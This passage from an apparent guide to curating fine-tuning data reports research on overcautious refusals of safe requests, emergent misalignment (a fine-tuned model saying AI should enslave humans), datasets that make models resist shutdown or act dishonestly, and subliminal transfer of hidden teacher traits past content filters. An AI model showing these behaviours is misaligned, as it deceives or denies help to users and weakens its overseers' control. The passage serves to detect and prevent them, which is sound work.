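Applying only a cap, with no scoring, raised the average by three points. The chat score rose as the share of ShareGPT data increased, but the shares of other data changed too.

Balancing the Tülu 3 pool hardly changed the average score (74.7 against 74.6), but it changed the scores for individual skills. More than half of that pool is one mathematics collection, so balancing cut the share of mathematics. The score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell from 81.2 to 76.0, and the programming score rose from 76.4 to 87.2.

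A gentler alternative to a cap is to weight each source by a root of its size:

$$w_i \propto n_i^{1/T}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples in a source. At *T* = 1 the weights are proportional to size, and they become more equal as *T* grows. If one source has a million examples and another has 1,000, the ratio of their weights is 1,000 to 1 at *T* = 1 and 10 to 1 at *T* = 3. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 3 to sample from Stack Exchange's many forums, so that programming would not crowd out cooking and travel. At a high *T*, a small source may have too few examples to fill its share, and the curator must then repeat some or accept a smaller share.

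Scores can also set proportions unintentionally. When Ivison and colleagues selected examples for seven tests at once, they first tried averaging each example's similarity to all seven. But similarities to GSM8K questions run higher than similarities to chat prompts, so mathematics would have dominated the ranking. Choosing the best remaining example for each test in turn raised the average test score from 47.9 to 50.9.

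Rare formats may need a guaranteed minimum, because a cap does not protect them. LIMA's 30 conversations were 3 per cent of its examples and removed almost all of its failures in dialogue. Zhou and colleagues also found that as few as six examples could determine whether the model could write text with a complex structure.

### Adding one source at a time

Caps and roots depend only on the sizes of the sources, so finding out what each source contributes requires training runs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from a base mix of 100,000 examples, added one source at a time, and compared each resulting model with one trained on the base mix alone. They used the results to decide what to include in the final mixture. OpenThoughts3, the largest source in the supervised data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, supplied 41 per cent of the examples.

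With this design, testing twenty sources takes twenty-one runs, while testing every combination of them would take more than a million. The design also shows which skill each source affects, so a source that helps only with tables can be kept in a small amount.

Testing a source by adding it to a small base mix will probably exaggerate its effect, good or bad. A source with 100,000 examples might make up half of the test mix but only a twentieth of the final one. The model trained on the larger mix also gets more training than the one trained on the base mix. A separate run that adds the same number of further examples from the base sources would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

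Two sources that teach the same skill can both look valuable when tested separately, even if the second adds little once the first is included. Removing each source in turn from the finished mixture reveals this overlap. If the score stays the same when either of two arithmetic sets is removed but falls when both are, the mixture needs only one of them.

Which sources appear worth including depends on the tests used. On Ivison and colleagues' seven tests, a random sample of the Tülu 3 pool averaged 74.7, compared with 73.3 for the official mixture. But about 12 per cent of the official mixture is data on safety and on requests that a model should decline, which none of the seven tests measures. A curator who tuned the proportions to this average would have cut that data first.

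### A budget example: score the pool or train on all of it

Each round of training costs about three forward passes per example, so two rounds cost about six. If the pool has *P* examples, the curator keeps *D* of them, and scoring takes *k* passes with a model of the same size as the student, selection is cheaper than training on everything when

$$kP + 6D < 6P$$

RDS+ takes one pass over the pool, so it saves computation if the curator keeps less than 83 per cent of the examples. IFD takes two passes, which lowers the limit to 67 per cent. Scoring by gradients takes about twelve, twice as much computation as training on the whole pool, but a smaller scoring model can reduce this. Nayak and colleagues found that a 135-million-parameter model could use gradients to choose examples for larger students. That model is about a fiftieth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter student, so its twelve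 passes take less computation than one pass of the student.

Ivison and colleagues report actual times. Training on 2.5 million examples took 62 hours on eight H100 processors, or 496 processor-hours, and computing the RDS+ vectors for the 4.8-million pool took 87. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, the options for that pool look like this:

| Plan | Scoring (hours) | Training (hours) | Total (hours) |
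|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all 4.8 million | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Score the pool, keep 480,000 | 87 | 95 | 182 |
| Random 480,000 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Random 920,000 | 0 | 182 | 182 |

Selection takes a fifth as much compute as training on everything. But it has to beat a random subset nearly twice as large, because the compute used for scoring could go toward training on more examples instead. When Ivison and colleagues included the compute for scoring, RDS+ beat random selection only if they kept roughly 326,000 examples or more. For a 10,000-example dataset from a pool this size, scoring would take far longer than training.

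It makes sense to find out how much data each skill needs before paying for scores. Training on random subsets of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 examples would take about 30 hours in total at this rate. If mathematics is still improving at 80,000 and chat stopped improving at 10,000, the next examples should be mathematics. In Cui and colleagues' test with Qwen3 1.7B, the overall score rose until 50,000 examples and then mostly levelled off, but an individual skill can still be improving when the overall score is not.

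Scoring once and training on ten different selections of 480,000 examples would take 1,037 hours, longer than one run on the whole pool. Smaller trials avoid this. The saved vectors can also be reused for later selections, so a team that tunes a new model every few months gets more from scoring than a team that will train only once.

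## How selection changes refusals, accuracy and safety

A dataset can raise a model's mathematics and programming scores while making it refuse harmless questions, invent facts or help with dangerous requests. Capability benchmarks barely measure these changes, so a curator who selects data by benchmark score won't notice them.

### Refusals: none, some and too many

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding refusals to a dataset. They took 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and added up to 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, most of which were refusals. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on each version with LoRA.

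Without safety examples in its training data, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000, or about 2 to 5 per cent of the data. With 2,000, the model also gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts that sound alarming, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

Adding 2,000 safety examples barely changed the scores on capability benchmarks. Scores on three question-answering tests moved by about 0.3 points or less, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

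Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT learn some of ChatGPT's refusals from the logs. A phrase filter that deletes every refusal can therefore undo safety training that nobody added deliberately.

Training on requests phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions than training on requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The safety set and the test should each include both forms.

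Newer base models show the same trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) repeated the recipe with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 safety examples. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts that only seem toxic rose above 20 per cent.

The wording of the refusals explains part of this. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety answers into a stock refusal and the reason for it, and trained base models on different combinations. Each dataset had 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with another Llama model as judge.

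| Safety answers in the training data | Harmful requests answered (two tests) | Safe but alarming requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% |
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% |
| Reason, then refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% |

Starting every safety answer with the same words seems to cause much of the refusal of safe requests, whatever the wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44 per cent of the safe requests. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised the figure from 39 to 55 per cent. The model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever a request contains an alarming word, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening.

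Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable when the stock refusals are left out of the training data. Their results on four sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) support this, with harmful compliance at 20 per cent after training on reasons alone and 21 per cent after training on refusals with reasons. But on one test of direct requests, Mistral 7B went from answering none to answering 8 per cent when trained on reasons that named the act. That increase may be acceptable for a general assistant, but a curator should measure it. Safety examples made up a fifth of these datasets, more than in the other experiments, which probably made the overcaution worse.

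Harmless examples reduce needless refusals most when they resemble the harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples built around words and phrases from the harmful training data reduced needless refusals much more than about 22,000 Alpaca examples did. In programming, for instance, "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary words, so a model trained to refuse requests for database attacks also needs examples of normal database work.

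It makes sense, then, to keep refusals, give each one a reason specific to the request, vary their openings, and include harmless requests that contain risky words. If a response omits the sentence that states the refusal, a user who wants to be told plainly that the model won't help may be left unsure. Moving that sentence to the end of the response avoids much of the overcaution without removing it.

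### Facts that the base model does not know

Training a model on a correct answer can make it less accurate if the answer contains a fact the model doesn't already know. Gudibande and colleagues suggested that such answers teach the model to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on short factual questions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

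They first tested which questions the base model, PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers. They classed a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was correct with all ten prompts, maybe known if it was correct with only some of them, weakly known if only sampled answers were correct, and unknown if no answer was correct.

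They then trained the model on equal-sized sets from each category and tested it on separate questions. The second column gives accuracy when training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data.

| Facts in the training set | All questions, stopped early | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
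| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The last column is the most worrying. After long training on unknown facts, the model failed nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before any training.

One of the unknown facts shows how this could happen. When asked where Benedict is located, the base model gave answers such as Louisiana and Texas, but the training answer was Hubbard County. The model can lower its loss by memorising that pair. Over thousands of similar examples, it can also learn to produce a specific name without support from its pretraining, and then do the same on other questions. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training data, so the effect was not limited to bad associations about places.

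A simple formula fits the results closely:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half the facts in a dataset are known and half are unknown. If the model has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 per cent. Once the model has learned the unknown half too, the figure drops to 36.4 per cent.

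The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. With early stopping, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. Developers often train on large instruction-tuning sets for only two or three passes, so the risk is lower for these than for small sets repeated many times. Gekhman and colleagues used one base model and only short answers, so their exact figures probably won't hold for other models or longer answers.

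Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know". When half of the training facts were unknown to the model, it got 43 per cent of the test questions right and 57 per cent wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers for the unknown half to "I don't know", the model attempted 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. It was therefore right on about 36 per cent of all questions and wrong on 22 per cent. For most uses, cutting wrong answers by 35 points seems worth losing seven points of correct ones.

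This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that a tuned model responds to questions it can't answer by imitating the training answers to questions it couldn't answer during tuning. If those training answers confidently gave names, the model will probably do the same.

### Selecting by familiarity

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer answers with a method called NOVA. The base model writes several answers to each prompt, and NOVA uses the model's internal vectors to measure how similar they are. A separate model then groups answers that imply one another and finds the group that matches the training answer. An example scores high if the sampled answers are similar and many of them mean the same as the training answer.

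NOVA ranks each example by familiarity and by a quality score, then averages the two ranks. Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the top 5 per cent of Alpaca-GPT4 and on several alternatives.

| Training data | Factual accuracy of biographies | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by instruction-following difficulty | 46.7 | 65.0 |
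| Top 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Selecting examples by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but a much worse assistant. Adding the quality score restored the conversation score and kept more than half of the gain in accuracy. The NOVA model's biographies had slightly more facts than those of the model trained on everything (33.8 against 32.0), so the gain in accuracy did not come from stating fewer facts.

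Some of the gain may come from training on less data, since even selection by difficulty raised accuracy by almost five points, and Si and colleagues did not compare their selections with a random 5 per cent of the data. Their results do show that combining familiarity with a quality score helps, because selecting by quality alone raised accuracy by only 1.8 points.

NOVA favours prompts whose sampled answers agree, which conflicts with usefulness scores such as answer divergence that favour prompts whose answers differ. Disagreement on a mathematics problem may mean that the problem is worth practising, but on a question about someone's birthplace it more likely means that the model doesn't know. A curator should therefore leave factual questions out of any ranking by difficulty or divergence, and instead sample the base model and keep the facts it sometimes gets right. If the model never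 gets a fact right, the curator can drop the example, change the answer to "I don't know", or put the source text in the prompt so that the model learns to read the fact instead of recalling it.

### When ordinary data weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can also undo a model's earlier safety training. This is a risk for anyone who starts from an instruct model, or who trains in several stages and puts the safety data in an early one. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that even ordinary, harmless data can have this effect. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that harmless examples do more damage when their internal vectors or gradients in the model resemble those of harmful examples.

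*DataShield* (2026) proposes that this happens because such fine-tuning makes a model more likely to comply with requests of every kind, even though it can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a natural result of training on instruction data, most of which shows an assistant doing what someone asked.

DataShield uses a small set of safety examples to find a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to compliance. It picks the layers that matter most for safety and removes training examples that would push the model along that direction. Because instruction tuning is supposed to make a model comply, a strict filter could remove clear, direct answers, which are often the best examples in a dataset.

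Mixing safety examples into the final stage is simpler. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that a few per cent could be enough, although they started from base models, which had no safety training to lose. With any defence, curators must rerun the safety tests after the last stage of training, even if that stage was only mathematics.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Training on narrow data can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this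 effect emergent misalignment.

The control experiments suggest that the apparent intent matters. When users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the assistant's answers still had the flaws, but the misalignment almost disappeared. Training on secure code did not cause misalignment. One reading is that the flawed code in the original data implied an assistant willing to harm its user, and the model learned to act like that assistant in general. A filter that scores only the answers would treat the original and classroom data alike, although they had very different effects.

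Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including rank-1 LoRA. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently across random seeds in only two of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes.

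*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed at first to repair the model almost immediately, but most of this apparent repair depended on response length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

The starting model also affects the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) successfully predicted from a model's internal vectors for particular questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. Some questions are thus much more likely than others to reveal misalignment, and a test with only a few questions may miss it.

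The evidence suggests that bad code or bad advice may cause the effect, but not that every batch will. Removing such data is usually right anyway. If a curator needs it, for instance to teach a model to recognise insecure code, the prompt should make that legitimate purpose clear.

Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains or requests the bad behaviour, uses the same idea as a defence, but it has its own risks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which the method made two of six models more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when asked. In another study it cites, three mitigations used in production reduced misalignment overall, but some of the remaining misalignment appeared only in particular contexts.

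### Side effects that readers don't expect

Unlike insecure code, which looks suspicious, some data with harmful side effects looks ordinary. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset of business skills.

Ye and colleagues built 6,575 small datasets that each make a model more likely to show an unwanted or unexpected behaviour, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. They asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the behaviour from a list of eight. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials. Because many datasets cause several of the behaviours, random guesses would have been right half the time.

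A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86 per cent of cases. That figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. If only the intended behaviour counts, the model scored 57 per cent and the researchers 21 per cent, where chance would give 12.5 per cent.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with these side effects, so their results can't be used to estimate how common the effects are in ordinary data. The results do show that reading a dataset is a poor way to rule out side effects. Asking a strong model to predict them takes little effort and can suggest what to test, but a dataset may still have side effects when the model predicts none.

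### Persona vectors as a screen

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues instructed a model to show the trait in one set of answers and avoid it in another. They computed the persona vector as the difference between the average internal vectors for the two sets.

To screen a training example, they compared the training answer with the answer that the model would have given by itself:

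$$\text{score} = v \cdot \bigl(a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr)$$

Here *v* is the trait direction, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the training answer, *y*′ is the model's own answer, and *a* is the model's average internal vector for an answer. A high score means training on the example would push the model towards the trait. The average score over a dataset predicts, before any training, how far the dataset would push the model.

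Subtracting the measurement for the model's own answer can change how training answers rank. Suppose one training answer measures 2.4 along the direction for flattery and the model's own answer to the same prompt measures 2.1. For a second prompt, the figures are 1.9 and 0.4. The first training answer is more flattering, but the second would probably change the model more, because it differs from the model's own answer by 1.5 rather than 0.3.

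The screen can run before any instruction tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found trait directions in Olmo 3 within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and those directions could still steer the finished instruct model.

An alternative is to have a judging model read each example and mark the trait. Chen and colleagues found that their vector screen also caught examples in real chat data that a judging model had passed. In some of these, the user asked a vague question and the assistant made up the missing details instead of asking for them. Each reply looks harmless, but many of them can teach a model to invent things. Since the two checks catch different examples, it is reasonable to use both, with the judge for open expressions of a trait and the vector for subtler ones.

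*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares the screen with methods that use gradients to trace behaviour back to training data. An influence function estimates how a model's response to a test prompt would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The paper's method, also called Concept Influence, instead estimates the change along a trait direction, so the result depends less on the wording of one response.

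Researchers made four datasets, each half harmless examples and half examples with one type of defect: bad medical advice, odd opinions, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained Qwen2.5 7B. Concept Influence reduced malicious answers most reliably. The vector methods were competitive on medical advice and opinions, where the training text is close in subject to the trait. The simplest vector method sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, probably because a wrong sum doesn't read as malicious.

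The last column assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Training answer along the trait direction | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Training answer minus the model's own answer | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 14 days |

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real data from OpenAssistant, using the base version of Qwen2 7B. Training on all the English conversations raised the conversation score from 38 to 67 and the malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the simplest vector method ranked safest gave the same conversation score and a malice score of 0.8. The difference in malice is small in absolute terms, and some of it may come from training on less data.

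As an alternative to removing examples, Lambert describes adding the trait direction to the model's internal vectors during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't need to move that way to fit the data. This would suit a dataset that is valuable but slightly too flattering. All these methods need a curator to name the trait first, so they can't replace open-ended tests of the trained model. The next section covers traits that pass from teacher to student through text in which no reader would notice them.

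### A before-and-after test

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* is a useful example of how to test a dataset. It compares the fine-tuned model with the starting model on eight unwanted behaviours, pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one, and also reports capability, coherence and refusals. Without the starting model's results, a curator can't tell whether fine-tuning caused a problem or the model already had it.

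A base model is a poor baseline for this comparison because it often doesn't answer at all. A better baseline is the same model trained on a mixture the team has already accepted. To test a new source, the team can add it to that mixture and compare the result with a run that instead adds the same number of ordinary examples of similar length.

The sizes below are suggestions.

| Test | Prompts | What to count |
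|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 300, as both questions and instructions | Answers that help |
| Safe requests with alarming words | 300, such as how to kill a process | Full answers, partial answers and refusals |
| Facts the base model knows | 300 | Right, wrong and declined |
| Facts it doesn't know | 300 | Wrong and declined |
| Open questions on unrelated subjects | 50, with 20 answers each | Misaligned answers, with incoherent ones counted separately |
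| Capability | The usual benchmarks | Scores and average answer length |

With 300 prompts, a rise from 5 to 10 per cent is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Answers to the same question are not independent, so 50 questions with 20 answers each give more information than five questions with 200 answers each.

Each version of the dataset needs at least three training runs with different seeds. Ye and colleagues found that retraining on some of their datasets did not reproduce the same side effect, so one run without side effects is weak evidence of safety. The team should also set limits before looking at the results, such as a rise of no more than three points in refusals of safe requests. Setting them early makes it harder to excuse a bad result when the mathematics score has gone up.

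If the model breaks a limit, removing one source at a time and retraining will usually find the cause. A persona vector or a judging model can then pick out the examples to remove from that source. The model retrained without those examples should be compared with one retrained after removing the same number from that source at random. If both improve equally, the screen picked the wrong examples, and reducing or dropping the whole source is safer.

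## Teacher traits that survive filtering

A student model can acquire a teacher model's preference from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, the teacher receives a system prompt saying that it loves an animal, such as cats, and then continues number sequences like "378, 232, 489, 550". A program discards any response containing anything except numbers and separators. The student, a second copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, it then names cats far more often than it did before training.

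Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5 7B. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the cat experiment on Qwen2.5 7B in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0 to 67.7 per cent, averaged over six runs (95 per cent interval 49.0 to 86.4).

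Their filter was stricter than a format check. A second model flagged any sequence with a possible link to cats, including the number 9 (for nine lives) and 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard character code. As a control, they trained another student on numbers the same model generated without the cat instruction. That student's internal vectors hardly moved in the direction associated with cats, so training on numbers does not by itself cause that shift.

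The effect nearly always requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Blank and colleagues trained several students on numbers generated by teachers whose outputs favored a particular animal.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Cat | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Cat | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Cat | 8.2% | 4.5% |
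| Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |

If the numbers had a hidden meaning that any model could detect, the other student models should have picked it up too, but even a Qwen2.5 model of a different size did not.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for teachers that are fine-tuned versions of the student. A simplified version goes like this:

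1. The teacher has the student's weights plus a small change δ, which gave it the preference.
2. The same weights produce the teacher's numbers, so δ also shifts those slightly. If J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight, the shift is Jδ.
3. Training the student to match the shifted outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ.
4. The dot product of this movement with δ is ‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it.

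Suppose δ is (2, 1) and one output depends only on the first weight, so J is (1, 0). The output shifts by 2, the student moves in the direction (2, 0), and the dot product with δ is 4. A student with another base model has a different J, such as (0, −1). To produce the same shift, it moves in the direction (0, −2), and the dot product with δ is −2. The guarantee no longer holds, and in any case the second model's weights have different functions from the first's.

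The argument covers one small training step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also doesn't quite fit the cat experiment, where teacher and student have identical weights and differ only in the system prompt.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, supply an argument for that case. Keep the model's weights fixed and ask which system prompt *s* would best predict the teacher's responses. If *s*\* is the prompt that the teacher actually had, the expected loss is

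$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{entropy of the responses under } s^{*} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^{*}} \,\|\, p_{s})$$

The first term doesn't depend on *s*. The second measures how far the model's predictions under *s* are from those under *s*\*, and it is zero when the two prompts are the same. So with enough unfiltered data, one can identify the prompt from the numbers. This shows that the data contain information about the preference, but not that a student will learn it.

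### The case for a LoRA artifact

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on training details. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect strengthens and then weakens as LoRA rank increases, and it vanishes when they train all the weights. The best rank differs by animal. They write that the effect for eagles peaks at rank 64, but in a table they report 35.3 per cent at rank 64 and 71.9 per cent at rank 128.

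The effect also depends on the system prompt. The students below trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt in every training example. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers.

| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
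| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| One that names ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

At rank 32, removing the system prompt lowers the rate from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. This is still above 8.9 per cent, perhaps because the model names wolves a little more often when the Qwen prompt is absent. The difference is probably not a weaker form of the effect, because the rate hardly changes with rank, and students trained with the ChatGPT prompt gave almost the same rate, 13.0 per cent, when tested with an empty prompt.

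Nief and colleagues traced the effect to particular words. Most of the preference appeared when they switched on the trained LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it disappeared when they switched them on everywhere except that word. Students trained with an empty system prompt sometimes acquired a preference too, which they traced to the chat template's markers.

An effect described as an "artifact" can still matter in practice. Many curators train with LoRA, and developers commonly deploy a model with the system prompt and template it had in training. The effect was strongest under these conditions, so testing the student with an empty prompt could miss a preference that users will see.

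### A single direction

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the internal vectors. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}\bigl[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{mean}\bigl[h_{\text{after}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{before}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\bigr]$$

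Here *h* is the model's internal vector and *x* is a request for numbers. The teacher's and student's vectors grew more alike as the student trained. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

This explains how training on numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Adding the vector makes the model talk about cats and also changes which numbers it tends to write, in ways specific to that model. A filter removes the talk about cats but not the changes in the numbers. When a student with the same weights learns to reproduce those changes, it learns the vector and therefore the preference.

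The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the preferences that the vector could induce directly (correlation 0.75). For four animals, the vector had no effect on the model's answers, and students did not acquire a preference for those animals either.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that, besides carrying meaning, the data reflects exactly where and how the bias acted inside the teacher.

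### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

The two accounts are fairly consistent. Nief and colleagues found that, at ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA weights could produce most of the effect, as expected if the student learns one vector. Blank and colleagues also found that prompted preferences did not transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

But full fine-tuning doesn't protect completely. When Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with a vector instead of a prompt, fully fine-tuned students still shifted towards the trait, though less than LoRA students did. In an earlier experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student only on the network's three extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. The student classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10 per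 cent for guessing. This result can't be an artifact of LoRA, because the student was fully trained. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the steering-vector account doesn't explain it either.

The papers report conflicting results for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser than the Adam family that most developers use. Nief and colleagues got similar results with SGD and Adam. Blank and colleagues got no transfer with SGD, even when they matched the training loss, and could not reproduce Nief and colleagues' result using the same settings. The conflict matters for explaining the transfer but makes little difference to someone who trains with Adam.

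Results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer through random numbers. Blank and colleagues, following earlier work, had a Llama model that preferred tigers paraphrase the Alpaca dataset while preserving its meaning, and a Llama student trained on the filtered paraphrases acquired the preference. The paraphrase test is more relevant to curators because paraphrased instructions are much closer to real training data than random numbers are.

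OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model. The strong results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 might come from LoRA at a favourable rank, or the effect might also occur with other training methods. Until somebody reproduces these results with a known method, they can't show how general the LoRA explanation is.

### Students often acquire a related trait

Testing only for the teacher's own preference can miss a change. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals to love, and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 had changed:

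$$\text{gain}(z, z') = \text{mean over questions of } \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(z')}{P_{\text{before}}(z')}$$

In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 per cent), some other answer gained more in the student than the teacher's trait did. For example, if the teacher's trait was a preference for emerald, green could gain more than emerald. The teacher's trait still gained the most in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in 30 if it had been no different from the other answers.

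After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for vermilion, a student's log-probability of answering "red" was 10.9 higher than a control student's, but its log-probability of answering "vermilion" was only 0.16 higher. A curator who searched the student's answers for "vermilion" would therefore have found almost nothing.

Log-probabilities also reveal changes too small to appear in a sample of answers. If an answer's probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, its log-probability rises by 4.6, but a sample of 100 answers would include it less than 10 per cent of the time. This may be why Zhao and Zhong found a clear pattern in Llama, where Nief and colleagues saw almost no change in the answers.

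Some of the shift is unrelated to any particular trait. Early in training, the probability of "blue", the original model's usual favourite, fell for 29 of the 30 teacher colours. A curator needs a control student trained on similar data from a neutral teacher to separate these general effects from a teacher's influence.

Steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector only partly predicted the pattern of gains, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. These correlations support the steering-vector account but don't prove it. All the students started from the same checkpoint as their teacher and were trained with rank-8 LoRA.

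### What a content filter can establish

Even if a filter finds no visible mention of a trait, no wrong answers of the kind it checks and no text in a forbidden format, the dataset may still carry the teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not identify the teacher's preferred animal by reading the numbers, so a stricter judging model is unlikely to help.

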